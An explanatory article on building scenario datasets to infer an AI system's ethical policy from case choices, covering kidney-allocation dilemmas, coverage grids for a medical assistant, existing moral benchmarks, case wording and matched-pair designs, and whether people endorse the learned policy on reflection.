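# Building Scenario Datasets to Learn an AI's Ethical Policy and Testing Whether People Endorse It on Reflection

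## The task: learning an ethical policy from cases

An AI system's ethical policy is a mapping from situations to choices that describes how the system resolves conflicts between moral considerations, such as honesty and kindness, or the competing claims of two patients. It covers situations the system has never faced, so a list of past decisions is not enough to define it. The policy need not be written down as text or a formula. For example, a chatbot that always states unwelcome medical news directly and always softens its criticism of users' poetry has a policy on candour.

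One way to specify or discover such a policy is to start from cases. A case is a description of a situation, with a question and a set of possible answers. Researchers present many cases to people or a machine, record the choices, and infer the pattern behind them. A scenario dataset is a collection of cases built for this purpose. Many of its cases are dilemmas, in which every option sacrifices something morally important.

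*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) offers three possible reasons to leave a moral decision to a computer. The decision may come too fast for a person, as when a self-driving car has a split second before a collision. It may be too small to bother anyone with, like the choice of a single online advertisement, although such choices matter in total. Or it may be hard to separate from a calculation that exceeds human abilities. This is the case in kidney exchange, where patients who each have a willing but incompatible donor trade donors with one another, and an algorithm searches for the best set of trades. When the algorithm cannot serve everyone, it needs some way to decide which patients come first.

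### Why not write the rules down

The alternative to learning a policy from cases is to state it in words. In their survey of 45 datasets, *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues (2026) call this the top-down approach and contrast it with bottom-up approaches, which take people's judgements as the baseline. Writing principles requires choosing between conflicting moral theories. Learning from judgements carries over the biases of the people who gave them, and risks mistaking what people think is right for what is right.

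Written rules leave gaps. The Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* in January 2016. The survey gave the example of a utility function (a formula that scores outcomes) covering an entire body of law. Even a literal rendition was then far out of reach, and it would have worked badly because legislators write laws on the assumption that somebody will apply them flexibly. Language models have since made a literal rendition less far out of reach, but it would still work badly for the same reason.

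Rules also conflict. AI companies now publish model specifications, documents that describe how their models should behave. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve leading models on over 300,000 generated scenarios that force a choice between values. It found that the specifications contain contradictions, ambiguities and passages too coarse to tell a better answer from a worse one. Where the models disagreed most, violations of the specification were 5 to 13 times as frequent. The researchers built the scenarios to provoke conflict, so these figures are weak evidence of how often rules fail in ordinary use, but they do show where the rules don't settle the answer. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that the human annotators and training algorithms that rank a model's answers must then use a good deal of discretion to settle it.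 Such decisions are therefore still made case by case, but out of public view.

A related technique, Constitutional AI, has a model critique and revise its own answers against a list of principles. This reduces the need for human verdicts on individual answers but leaves open which principles go on the list, a question *Justice After Identity* (2026) raises.

People are often surer of cases than of principles. In *Equity and Principles* (1982), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin describes working in the mid-1970s with a United States commission on the ethics of experiments on human subjects. Its eleven members were five scientists and six non-scientists, including lawyers and theologians. They came close to agreement on almost every detailed recommendation, as long as they took one class of hard cases at a time and compared it with clearer ones. When they asked which principles justified their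 recommendations, the Catholics cited Catholic principles and the humanists cited humanist ones. Toulmin wrote that they were plainly "surer" of the shared judgements than of the principles behind them.

This account covers only one committee and comes from a participant who was arguing a thesis about rules. It also raises a problem for learning from cases. Two commissioners who have agreed on every case so far, but for different reasons, may disagree on the next one, and the record of their agreement does not show how either would decide it.

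Toulmin also thought that a society needs rules. Drawing on Peter Stein's history of Roman law, he recounted that the priests who judged disputes in early Rome cited no rules. Rules came in partly because the priests had too many cases to handle alone, and the junior judges who took on some of them were trusted less. An AI system that decides thousands of cases for strangers looks much more like a junior judge than a priest, which is a reason to want even a learned policy in a form that people can read and check.

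### Guiding a machine and measuring one

Eliciting choices in cases serves two purposes, which are easy to confuse because the cases can be identical.

Researchers may want people's choices to guide a machine. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) used people's answers to allocation dilemmas to set the priorities of a kidney-matching algorithm. Because people disagree, the method learns a distribution over ways of ranking patients instead of averaging the answers into one ranking. The algorithm samples from this distribution during matching. Here people's answers are the standard, so an algorithm that departs from them is in error.

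Researchers may instead want to know what policy a machine already has, in which case they infer it from the machine's own choices, as in the stress test of model specifications. They don't treat those choices as a standard. The inferred policy is accurate if it predicts what the machine will choose next, however objectionable those choices are. If researchers ask the machine a confused question, they get a false picture of it but don't change it. The same mistake in a question put to people can cause a fault in the machine that their answers are meant to guide.

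In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) did both. They first measured the preferences of several language models from 2024 and 2025 by giving them kidney cases from earlier studies with human participants. Most of the models shared the human majority's preference for younger patients and lighter drinkers. When the patients differed only in their number of dependent family members, however, Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the patient with fewer, while most people favoured the one with more. The models' answers also varied far less than people's. About 17% of human answers favoured the less popular patient, compared with 0.2% to 6% of each model's answers.

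The team then trained four open models on 3,960 choices, thirty from each of 132 people, and tested them on ten further choices by each person. The most accurate model, Qwen-3-14B, predicted 58% of those further choices before training and 77% afterwards, roughly as well as a simple decision tree fitted to the same data. This training is a form of guidance, and its success is measured by how often the model matches the answers people happened to give.

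### One kidney, two patients

Suppose one kidney is available. Patient A is 55, has two dependants and could expect to gain 10 years of life from the transplant. Patient B is 32, has no dependants and could expect to gain 20 years. Who should get it? The features of a case are the named properties that may bear on the choice, which here are age, dependants and expected years gained.

Real allocation also depends on medical compatibility, logistics and regulation, which the example leaves out. But the example is close to the cases researchers use, and it divides people. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between a patient with an elderly dependant and 10 years to gain and a patient with no dependants and 20 years to gain. The patients also differed in waiting time, body weight and expected working hours. The answers split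 53% to 47% in favour of the patient with the dependant.

The first step is to choose the cases. Younger patients usually have more years to gain from a transplant, and some people use age as a stand-in for life expectancy, as did eight of the twenty members of the public interviewed about kidney allocation in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025). If the younger patient has more to gain in every case, the answers can't show whether people care about youth itself. The dataset therefore also needs patients such as a 32-year-old with few years to gain and a 55-year-old with many. The next step is to write the cases and set the answer options, including whether respondents may ask for a coin toss.

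The researcher infers a policy from the answers, either by writing rules or by fitting a choice model, which is a formula that predicts choices from features. Suppose the answers fit a model in which each dependant counts as much as six extra years of life and age doesn't count. Patient A, with 10 years and two dependants, then scores 22 against B's 20, so the policy gives A the kidney. The researcher checks the policy on held-out cases, which were not used to infer it.

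A policy also applies to cases very different from the ones it was learned from. By the same arithmetic, a patient with eight dependants starts with a bonus of 48 years. Hardly anyone who answered questions about one or two dependants meant that, and three of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed considered only whether a patient had any dependants, so for them the eighth adds nothing. The number and variety of cases the dataset needs depend on how much the policy will be used on cases this different from the original ones.

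The researcher can now give the same cases to a language model, infer its policy and compare it with the one inferred from people. The last step is to go back to the respondents and show them the policy their answers imply. A childless respondent would learn that the policy chooses a parent of two over a childless patient who would gain eleven more years. Some of the interviewees had objected that counting dependants is unfair to people without children. The researcher would then ask whether the respondent still accepts the policy after seeing this consequence and hearing the arguments on both sides.

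### First answers and considered ones

This last step is meant to elicit what moral philosophers call considered judgements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, John Rawls defines a considered judgement as a moral judgement that someone makes with the ability, the opportunity and the desire to get it right. In the kidney example, this means the respondent knows what life on dialysis involves, is not frightened or upset, and has no relative on the waiting list.

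Reflective equilibrium, also from Rawls, is the state a person reaches by adjusting their judgements and principles until they agree. Someone who believes the kidney should go wherever it adds the most years, but still wants patient A to have it, must revise or give up one of these views, and neither automatically takes priority. In the narrow version, the person looks for principles that fit their initial judgements and corrects a few irregularities in them. In the wide version, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant background theory, and may give up any initial judgement. Rawls conceded that nobody completes the wide version, but it can still inform a more modest exercise. *Justice After Identity* suggests that language models could help with this process by producing counterexamples and spotting inconsistent judgements, but warns that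 fluency does not prove moral reliability.

A person reflectively endorses a policy if they still accept it after seeing its consequences, the reasons for it and the objections to it. This is a weaker condition than equilibrium across everything the person believes. Iason Gabriel made reflective endorsement the aim of alignment in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). The paper argues that learning from people's existing choices cannot by itself make an AI system ethical, because people sometimes choose out of ignorance or malice, and people who have had little learn not to ask for more. Correcting for missing information helps only partly, since a well-informed person can still want to harm someone. Philosophers dispute how much authority reflection deserves, but endorsement after reflection is a different target from agreement with people's first answers.

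*Effect of discussion and deliberation on the public's views of priority setting* (Dolan, Cookson and Ferguson, 1999) reports an experiment in York in which sixty patients from two general practices met twice in small groups, a fortnight apart. At the start, about half wanted the health service to give lower priority to smokers, heavy drinkers and users of illegal drugs. By the end, many of them no longer did. Across the 21 patient characteristics on the questionnaire, 105 answers moved from higher or lower priority to equal priority, and only 17 moved away from it. A policy that reproduced every answer on the first questionnaire would be perfect by the usual measure, but it would give heavy drinkers lower priority, which many of the people who supplied its data would reject two weeks later.

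Some of this change is just wavering. Boerstler and colleagues repeated the same kidney questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and on the controversial ones people departed from their more usual answer about 10% to 18% of the time. But wavering is unlikely to explain why so many of the York answers moved in the same direction. Some of the change seems to come from thinking about reasons. Two of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed reversed their view on whether dependants matter when the interviewer asked them to explain it.

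The York groups had not reached equilibrium either. The share who would give lower priority to people "largely responsible for their own illnesses" rose slightly, from 28% to 35%, while support for giving lower priority to smokers and drinkers fell. As a group, they had moved toward the principle but away from its most familiar applications. To find a policy they would endorse, a researcher would have had to show them this and ask again.

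### Beyond the cases anyone can test

The Future of Life Institute survey asked early on whether designers should formulate a machine's ethics directly or have the machine learn it from human behaviour, brains and writings. Learning seemed the easier way to get an objective result in a limited domain. But people may be unable to inspect what the machine has learned, and the machine may misread context or overfit, following the quirks of its training cases so closely that it errs on others.

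The survey proposed checking the learned ethics by reading its content and by trying it out in various settings. Neither check fully addresses the problem that most worried the survey's contributors. A system much more capable than the ones tested could take more actions and form more plans, so its ethics would have to generalise "in a way that we could not test in reality". To generalise here means to make the intended choices in cases unlike those the system learned from. The survey suggested building simulated environments as ethically complex as the real world and setting up scenarios inside them. It acknowledged that courage or love might lose most of their complexity in a simulation, and that the simulated beings might have moral standing.

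Kidney allocation is the kind of limited domain that the survey described as tractable, but even there the usual test is narrow. Dickerson and colleagues scored their trained models on held-out choices that involved the same three features as the training choices: age, drinking and dependants. An accuracy of 77% on those choices is no evidence of how well the models would handle a patient with eight dependants, or the question of who should get the last ventilator. A general-purpose assistant will face questions that differ even more from its training cases, and whoever builds its scenario dataset has to guess beforehand which of those questions matter.

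## Deciding which situations and value conflicts to cover

If the builder writes this guess down before writing any cases, other people can correct it. One way to write it down is in a coverage plan, where the builder states where people will use the policy and lists the settings, the people involved, the stakes and the values that may conflict. The builder then combines these lists in a grid, in which each cell is a kind of situation, and decides which cells need cases.

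### A grid for a medical assistant

Suppose a group of hospitals wants a chatbot that answers questions from patients, their relatives and staff. It will not allocate organs or ventilators, so the plan can leave those decisions out. A first version might use these lists:

| Dimension | Entries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | online advice service, hospital ward, hospice | 3 |
| Person asking | patient, relative, clinician | 3 |
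| Stakes | minor, grave | 2 |
| Values in conflict | any two of honesty, kindness, autonomy (the patient's right to decide), physical safety and privacy | 10 |

Five values make ten pairs, so the grid has 3 × 3 × 2 × 10 = 180 cells. In one cell, a relative on a hospital ward asks the assistant not to tell a patient that her cancer has spread, so honesty conflicts with kindness and the stakes are grave.

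Some cells may not need cases, and a builder who records the reason for each deletion makes it easier for a nurse or a geneticist to spot a mistaken one. For example, the builder might delete the privacy conflicts in which the patient is the one asking, because patients mostly ask about themselves. Four of the ten pairs involve privacy, so this removes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 cells and leaves 156. But a patient with a hereditary cancer may ask whether her sister, who was treated at the same hospital, carries the gene. Honesty then conflicts with the sister's privacy, so the builder has to restore the six cells for that pair, which brings the total to 162.

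Three cases per cell would come to 486, but an even spread is only a starting point. Situations that come up every day deserve more cases, and so do rare ones where a bad answer could kill someone. Records of what people already ask will show which situations are common, but deciding which are dangerous takes judgement.

The grid grows quickly with each new value. A sixth value, fairness, adds five pairs and therefore 90 cells. One list discussed below has 301 values, which make 45,150 pairs even before counting settings and stakes. The builder can use broader groups of values, but a broad group can hide a conflict. For example, "safety" covers both the danger of an illness and the danger of its treatment. Without broader groups, most cells will stay empty, and the builder should record which ones in the plan.

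### Where the lists come from

A grid can reveal gaps only along the dimensions it includes. If nobody thinks to include privacy, the grid won't show that scenarios about privacy are missing. Researchers have drawn their lists from several kinds of sources, and each kind leaves out different things.

One way to choose situations is to start from moral theory. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues built MoralChoice, a dataset for surveying the choices of language models, from ten rules that the philosopher Bernard Gert proposed as the basis of common morality. Some rules forbid harm, such as killing or causing pain, and others forbid breaches of trust, such as deceiving or cheating. Every case offers two actions, at least one of which breaks a rule.

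The dataset has two halves. For the low-ambiguity half, GPT-4 wrote 1,142 drafts. The researchers removed duplicates and kept the 687 cases in which a majority of three annotators found one action clearly better. In one case, a driver can wait for a pedestrian or accelerate into them. For the high-ambiguity half, the researchers wrote ten cases by hand for each rule, used an older OpenAI model to generate 2,000 more, and kept 680 after removing duplicates and nonsense. In one of these, someone must decide whether to help their terminally ill mother end her life. Only the high-ambiguity half consists of dilemmas, since a driver who waits for a pedestrian gives up nothing of moral weight.

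Starting from rules ensures that every rule gets some cases, but it doesn't ensure coverage of settings or roles, which the rules do not mention. The MoralChoice researchers acknowledge that their dataset may underrepresent some topics and overemphasise others. The rules are also mostly prohibitions, so a value like kindness is covered only indirectly. For example, MoralChoice includes white lies, but it has a rule against deception and none for kindness, which has to count as avoiding pain.

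*DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024) started from everyday actions on which people were likely to disagree, taken from Social Chemistry, an earlier collection drawn from Reddit. GPT-4 turned each action into a short dilemma. For instance, "Eating a food you don't like" became a dinner at the home of a friend who has worked hard on the meal. The model then wrote a bad outcome for each choice, listed the people affected and named the values involved, such as care and honesty. This produced more than 50,000 dilemmas. The researchers kept the 301 values that appeared in at least 100 dilemmas. They then sorted the dilemmas into 17 topics and drew 80 from each, for a total of 1,360.

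The resulting dataset is balanced by topic, but not by value or stakes. When the researchers sorted the values under Aristotle's virtues, truthfulness accounted for more than half. The stakes range from a slice of a roommate's pizza to a drug company hiding harmful side effects, with no plan for how many cases fall at each level. Dropping rare values makes the statistics more reliable, but a rare value may matter most in a setting such as a hospice. GPT-4 both wrote the dilemmas and named the values in them, so any consideration it tends to overlook is likely to be missing from both, and the value labels will not reveal the gap.

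A third approach is to ask ethicists which features of a situation matter. Aijaz, Batra and colleagues did this in *Moral Compass*, and their list includes the severity, duration and utility of an action's consequences, the intention behind it, and the principles it upholds or violates. They collected 13,576 real cases from 28 Reddit forums and used a language model to fill in the features. Four of the features have a fixed set of values: three each for severity, utility and intention, and two for duration. Counting the cases in each of the 54 possible combinations could reveal gaps that a list of topics would not, such as a shortage of well-meant actions with serious long-term effects.

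The features include less detail about setting, which is recorded only as a "domain" in a few free words. They also depend on how accurately the model interpreted each post, and the eight ethicists checked its work on only 32 cases. The researchers concede that some posts may be exaggerated or invented, but this matters less for coverage because an invented quarrel can still make a good case.

*D2VBench* (Hao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) started from a list of 158 values. For each value, language models generated settings and the roles people play in them, then wrote a dilemma from the viewpoint of each role. Human annotators checked the dilemmas and made them more complex. In one, a pesticide dealer wants to switch to safer products after his stock has poisoned a river. The annotators added a government ban, a father who accuses him of betraying the family, and competitors who threaten a boycott.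 The dataset has 10,000 cases, all in Chinese. Of the four methods, this one comes closest to filling in a grid, because it deliberately varies the setting and role.

The researchers call their list of values "bottom-up", although experts drew it up using established theories, including Maslow's hierarchy of needs. The list also strongly affected the balance of the dataset, which has 1,235 cases on human rights and 188 on health, roughly the opposite of what a hospital would want. The researchers say they spread the cases evenly over the 158 values. If so, each value has about 63 cases, which implies that the experts divided human rights into about twenty values and health into about three. Subjects that they divided more finely would then have received more cases.

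### What people ask about unprompted

Builders can also start from problems that people raise themselves. For *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas*, Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues (2022) collected 108,307 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a conflict they were part of and ask whether they were in the wrong.

The researchers first tried to list the topics by hand. Six of them read twenty posts each, and their labels agreed only about 30% of the time. One tried to add the categories that the sample had missed but found no end to them, because if school was a category, gyms, shops and churches could be too. So they used an algorithm to group posts with similar vocabulary, named the groups themselves and asked 285 people online whether the names fitted. The final 47 topics covered about 94% of the posts.

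Most posts fitted two topics better than one, such as family and money. The 47 topics make 1,081 pairs, and the public's posts were spread unevenly across them. An even spread would have put about 90 posts in each pair, but 685 pairs had fewer than 50, including 33 that had none. Some pairs, such as restaurants and music, were more common than chance would predict even though neither topic sounds moral. Someone choosing pairs from moral theory would be unlikely to think of that combination.

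Communication and relationships were the most common topics, and manners featured prominently. There was no medical topic, which the researchers attributed to the rarity of medical dilemmas in daily life. Nicholas Carroll, a philosopher on the team, said in an Australian National University news article that the posts were mostly about what philosophers would call conventional norms. Letting passengers off a crowded train before boarding is one such norm. Philosophers usually distinguish conventional norms from moral norms, such as keeping promises, and leave them out of moral theory. Carroll concluded that "the realm of morality is far larger than philosophers ordinarily think it is".

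The forum itself accounts for some of this gap. Its rules ban posts about violence, revenge and reproductive autonomy, its format favours quarrels between people who know each other, and its posters are self-selected. So we cannot infer from the study what share of ordinary moral problems are about manners, or whether medical dilemmas are rare in ordinary life. But it does show that people treat many problems as moral that the standard thought experiments leave out. Manner matters for the medical assistant too, since a patient may not mind hearing the truth about her illness but strongly object to hearing it in front of her son. The grid above probably needs another dimension for how the assistant says something.

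The sources also overlap. Chiu and colleagues took their starting actions from Reddit and checked the realism of their dilemmas against posts from r/AmItheAsshole, and the Moral Compass cases come from Reddit too. Pooling all three collections would therefore add less variety than their combined size implies. None of them covers hospices in much depth, so the hospitals would learn more by asking their nurses what they argue about.

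### Dilemmas without right answers

LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, objects to using philosophy's ready supply of dilemmas as tests. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. LaCroix points out that Philippa Foot, who introduced the problem in 1967, was writing about abortion. She used trolleys because people have fewer fixed opinions about them than about abortion.

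Philosophers use the trolley problem to compare cases. Most people would divert the trolley but would not push a man off a bridge to stop it, although either act kills one person and saves five. Philosophers then look for what explains the difference. Explaining why people have these intuitions doesn't show whether the intuitions are correct. LaCroix therefore considers it a category mistake to say that a machine has behaved ethically because it resolved the dilemma in a particular way. If the machine's answers are judged against a survey, the test measures how closely the machine agrees with the people surveyed.

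His main example is the Moral Machine experiment, an online game that collected nearly 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. One of its creators said its purpose was purely descriptive. But a month after the results came out, he and some colleagues proposed using such data to automate ethical decisions by a kind of vote.

The objection has less force against other kinds of case. LaCroix criticises Bjørgen, Madsen and colleagues (2018) for proposing dilemmas as benchmarks in *Cake, death, and trolleys*, but they also thought philosophers' dilemmas were poorly suited to the job. They preferred two other kinds of case, one of which is easy for people but not necessarily for machines, such as whether to bake the user a cake or kill them. These cases have a right answer on any view that anyone holds, as do the low-ambiguity cases in MoralChoice.

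Other cases arise only for machines. Bjørgen and colleagues describe a lorry that can take control from its driver when there are people in its path. This ability would stop a terrorist from driving into a crowd, but it would also let hijackers stop the lorry by standing in front of it. A coverage plan needs a separate category for such cases, because records of human disputes are unlikely to contain them.

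Thought experiments can still be useful in a dataset if they come in contrasting pairs. Someone who would divert the trolley but not push the man shows that they care about more than the number of deaths, whether or not they are right to.

In 2025, LaCroix and Luccioni went further, arguing in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* that a benchmark for ethics is impossible. A benchmark consists of a dataset and a way to measure performance against correct answers. Calling an answer to a moral question correct, they say, assumes that there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion and that we can know them. Philosophers dispute this assumption. LaCroix and Luccioni take no side, but they object that researchers who build ethics benchmarks make it without defending it.

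They also argue that even if moral facts existed, no dataset could include all of the world's many rare situations, and a machine that meets one for the first time may do serious harm. They suggest talking about values instead of ethics, because this forces researchers to say which values they mean and whose they are.

The long-tail argument bears most directly on coverage, and it is a good reason not to treat a high score as proof that a machine is ethical. Testing can still reveal clear failures. If a system would rather kill its user than bake a cake, we know it has failed without having to settle the nature of moral facts or list every rare situation.

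For real dilemmas, the natural reply is that a dataset can describe a policy without certifying it as correct. Chiu and colleagues do roughly this. They say their dilemmas have no definitive right answers, and they report which values each model tends to favour. LaCroix accepts part of the reply, granting that survey data can measure what is socially acceptable, but he complains that researchers often present the data as something more.

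But someone who relies on the reply can no longer rank models from less to more ethical, which is easy to forget. Hao and colleagues had annotators mark the option in each case that best fits "universal values", gave that option one and a half times the weight of the others, and published a ranking with GPT-5.1 at the top. Such a ranking goes beyond description, so it needs a defence of the annotators' choices.

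The description also holds only for the kinds of situation in the dataset. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, found that when several models answered the same questions repeatedly, their rankings of values were more stable on DailyDilemmas than on survey questions about subjects such as crime and technology. A model's preferences in everyday dilemmas may therefore be a poor guide to its preferences elsewhere.

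The reply is also more convincing when the goal is to measure an AI than when it is to guide one, because a hospital that bases its assistant's policy on people's choices still owes its patients a reason for doing so.

### Checking the cases against the plan

Once a draft dataset exists, the builder can label each case with its cell and count the cases in each. Empty cells are the easiest fault to see. A cell may be empty because the situation never occurs, because it is rare, or because the source excludes it. A medical dataset drawn from r/AmItheAsshole would contain little or nothing about abortion however many posts the builder collected, because the forum bans the subject. The builder then has to write the missing cases or find another source. If neither is possible, the builder should warn people in the documentation not to rely on the policy for those cases.

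A dominant setting is harder to notice because the total may look impressive. Suppose 400 of the 486 medical cases come from the online advice service. A policy that gets all of these right and every ward and hospice case wrong still scores 82%. Counting cases and reporting results separately for each setting reveals the problem.

The third fault is having many cases that repeat one conflict. White lies about a friend's cooking, a haircut and a poem all involve the same conflict between honesty and kindness. Hao and colleagues used software to remove scenarios with similar meanings, but such software may well keep all three, since they share little except the conflict. Aijaz and colleagues enlarged their dataset by having a model vary small details of real cases, which adds more stories than conflicts. Some repetition is useful because changing one detail at a time shows which details matter,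 but a hundred variations on one story carry much less information than a hundred unrelated cases.

To find repeats and gaps, a reviewer can label each case's conflict in a few words, such as "honesty against kindness, minor stakes", and sort the labels. The reviewer should not be whoever wrote the cases, because a writer who never thought of privacy is unlikely to notice that it is missing.

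## Writing the cases and the answer options

Once the coverage plan is ready, someone has to turn each cell into a case that a person or a model can answer. This requires small decisions about facts, probabilities and wording, and some of these decisions can change the answers as much as the moral question does.

### Making one case

In the case where a son asks the medical assistant not to tell his mother that her cancer has spread, the builder wants to set honesty against kindness, but other values can also affect the answers. Some respondents may side with the mother because they think her son has no right to know her results, which is a concern about privacy. The builder can prevent this by adding that she has given him access to her records. Autonomy is harder to remove because, if she asks about her scan, honesty and her right to decide both favour telling her. The builder should therefore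 list both values on that side.

The next step is to add the facts. Respondents will want to know whether the result is certain, when she would otherwise hear it, and whether waiting would affect her treatment. If the case doesn't answer these questions, people will assume different answers and judge different cases.

Probabilities need the same care. In *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, researchers told participants that specific outcomes "will" happen. Most of the participants' probability estimates were still below 100%, and the estimates correlated with their choices. Participants were also surer that killing one person would save five in "impersonal" dilemmas than in "personal" ones, where the agent typically harms the victim directly. Someone who refuses to push a man off a bridge may therefore partly doubt that his body would stop the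 trolley.

Some of the cases also need to state risks, because a dataset in which every outcome is certain is little help with risky choices. In *Why we need more than just data to create ethical driverless cars*, Lazar and Klein (2018) imagine a car that must choose between a 10% chance of killing a child and a 50% chance of killing a pensioner. If we weigh each death by its probability, the car should protect the pensioner unless the child's life counts more than five times as much. Knowing that people would save the child if both deaths were certain doesn't tell us whether they value the child's life that highly.

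The options come last. The obvious thing for a hospital assistant to do is refer the patient to her doctor, and if the case offers that option, most people may take it without weighing honesty against kindness at all. If the builder leaves it out without a reason, respondents will wonder why. The case needs a fact that closes this exit:

> It is 10 p.m. on a hospital ward. Maria, who is 68, asks the ward's chat assistant whether her cancer has spread. A scan has confirmed that it has. Her doctor will tell her at 9 a.m., when her son will be there, and the wait will not affect her treatment. Her son, who has her permission to see her records, has asked the assistant not to tell her tonight. Maria says that if the assistant won't answer, she will take that as a yes. About seven in ten patients who hear such news alone at night are badly distressed until morning, compared with about three in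 ten who hear it with family present. What should the assistant do?
>
> A. Tell Maria that the scan shows the cancer has spread.
>
> B. Tell Maria that the scan results are not back yet.

The figures are invented, and a real case would need the hospitals' own.

The builder then checks that neither option is likely to be chosen for an irrelevant reason. These two are about equally long, and neither contains a loaded word such as "lie" or "cruel". Both describe only what the assistant does. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) similarly told their writers to describe specific actions and leave out expected outcomes and personal opinions. They also shuffled the options, because people and models may favour an option for its position in the list. People can also reject an option because nobody in the story has a reason to choose it.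 To prevent this, Hao and colleagues had an annotator add plausible motives for the less admirable actions in each case, along with their severe consequences.

### Four ways to produce cases

A builder who needs hundreds of cases can't give each one this much attention, and each way of producing them faster gives something up.

Generating cases from a template takes the least work. Suppose a kidney template allows three ages, three numbers of dependants and three numbers of years gained. That makes 27 possible patients and 351 pairs of different patients, and a short program can write them all. The builder knows exactly how the patients in each pair differ, and can make sure that youth doesn't always come with more years to gain. But the cases read like forms, and the builder has to remove some absurd combinations. Each added feature also increases the number of answers needed. Awad, Dsouza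 and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, say that the required sample size grows exponentially, and that the Moral Machine could vary nine features at once only because of its unusual scale.

Experts who know the setting can write realistic cases. A hospice nurse, for example, will know what families ask for. Choi and colleagues paid graduate students and graduates about $18 an hour to add two options to each existing dilemma, aiming for at least fifteen dilemmas in about two hours. That is roughly $2.40 per dilemma, not counting the half-hour of training and the researchers' review of every entry. Writing whole cases from scratch would cost more.

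Real disputes supply details that few people would think to invent, but they rarely contain just one conflict, and they often lack a fact that matters. The builder also has to disguise the people involved, which isn't necessary with fiction. Choi and colleagues based 156 of their dilemmas on film synopses, which GPT-5 rewrote as short stories with two options. They told GPT-5 to create a conflict of values if a synopsis had no clear one, so some of these conflicts may come mostly from the model.

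*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) extracted 185 dilemmas from four novels by Hugo, Austen, Melville and Dostoevsky, and used the 156 that passed an automatic logic check to train a model. *Les Misérables* supplied the largest share, and compassion was the most frequent competing value. A few books can skew what the whole pool covers. Famous plots are also a problem when the respondent is a language model, because its training data may include the ending and what critics wrote about it.

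Language models can also write the cases. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o models write scenarios patterned on four existing dilemmas, along with possible actions, their consequences and arguments on both sides. This is quick, but scenarios based on only four dilemmas may not vary much, and having people check the output reduces the time saved. In the same study, trained human judges scored the generated reasoning. Their agreement was about 0.7, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, so they still disagreed about some of it.

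| Method | Cost | Control over features | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Low per case once written | High | Low |
| Expert writing | High | Fairly high | High if the writer knows the setting |
| Adapted disputes | Medium, mostly editing | Low | High |
| Model generation with checks | Low to write, medium to check | Medium | Varies |

The methods combine well. The hospitals could collect disputes from nurses, have an expert cut each one down to a single conflict, and then use a template or a model to vary the details. The builder should record which methods produced each case, so that nobody later mistakes a difference between methods for a difference between settings.

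### Matched pairs

A single case shows what people choose but not why. A matched pair is two cases that differ in only one feature, so any systematic difference in the answers should come from that feature.

In the kidney example, patient A (55, two dependants, 10 years to gain) competes with patient B (32, no dependants, 20 years to gain). The matching case is identical except that patient A has no dependants. Suppose the researcher randomly assigns 100 people to each case, and 58 choose A in the first and 12 in the second. Giving A two dependants then raised support for A by 46 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12. The first case alone couldn't have shown this, because some people might have chosen A out of sympathy for an older patient.

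The result holds only against this background. If B stood to gain 40 years, two dependants might sway hardly anyone.

Some features are difficult to change alone. To test whether age matters apart from years gained, the researcher could change patient A's age to 32 and keep the gain at 10 years. But respondents may wonder why such a young patient would gain so little, and some will imagine a drug habit and hold it against him. The researcher can avoid this by giving the reason in both cases, such as a heart condition that limits the gain to 10 years at either age.

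The researcher must also decide whether the same people see both cases. If they do, the researcher can compare each person's two answers, but people may notice what has changed and try to look consistent or fair. Showing each case to a separate group avoids this, but it requires more respondents and reveals only the average effect.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, built matched cases on a large scale. They started from the high-ambiguity half of MoralChoice. In one case, a gang has kidnapped a group of hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. GPT-4o then wrote up to three variants of each case, all intended to make breaking the rule more attractive:

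- The consequentialist variant spells out the benefits. Killing the leader "could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes by the gang".
- The emotional variant describes suffering, here the hostages' terrified screams on a recording.
- The relational variant replaces strangers with people close to the reader, so that the hostages become "your family".

After manual review, Sauter and Schirmer had 302 base cases with 585 variants. They tested 22 language models on these, asking each question 60 times with different formats and option orders. They also had 132 people answer 20 of the cases. Each person saw only one version of a case, and the researchers compared the share of people who chose the rule-breaking action with a model's probability of choosing it.

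Nearly all the models shifted toward breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, the consequentialist variants shifted them most, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among those that responded more to emotion and relationships. People shifted by 12 points when the case involved someone close to them, 11 when it described suffering and 8 when it stated the benefits.

A model could also agree with people on the base cases but not change its answers on the variants where people changed theirs. GPT-4o mini matched the human majority's leaning on 65% of the base cases, while OpenHermes-2.5, a small open model, matched it on only 35%. But OpenHermes's answers shifted more like people's on the consequentialist and emotional variants. This is a strong reason to include matched cases in a dataset, since a test with only the base versions would have favoured GPT-4o mini and would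 not have shown how the models responded to the variants.

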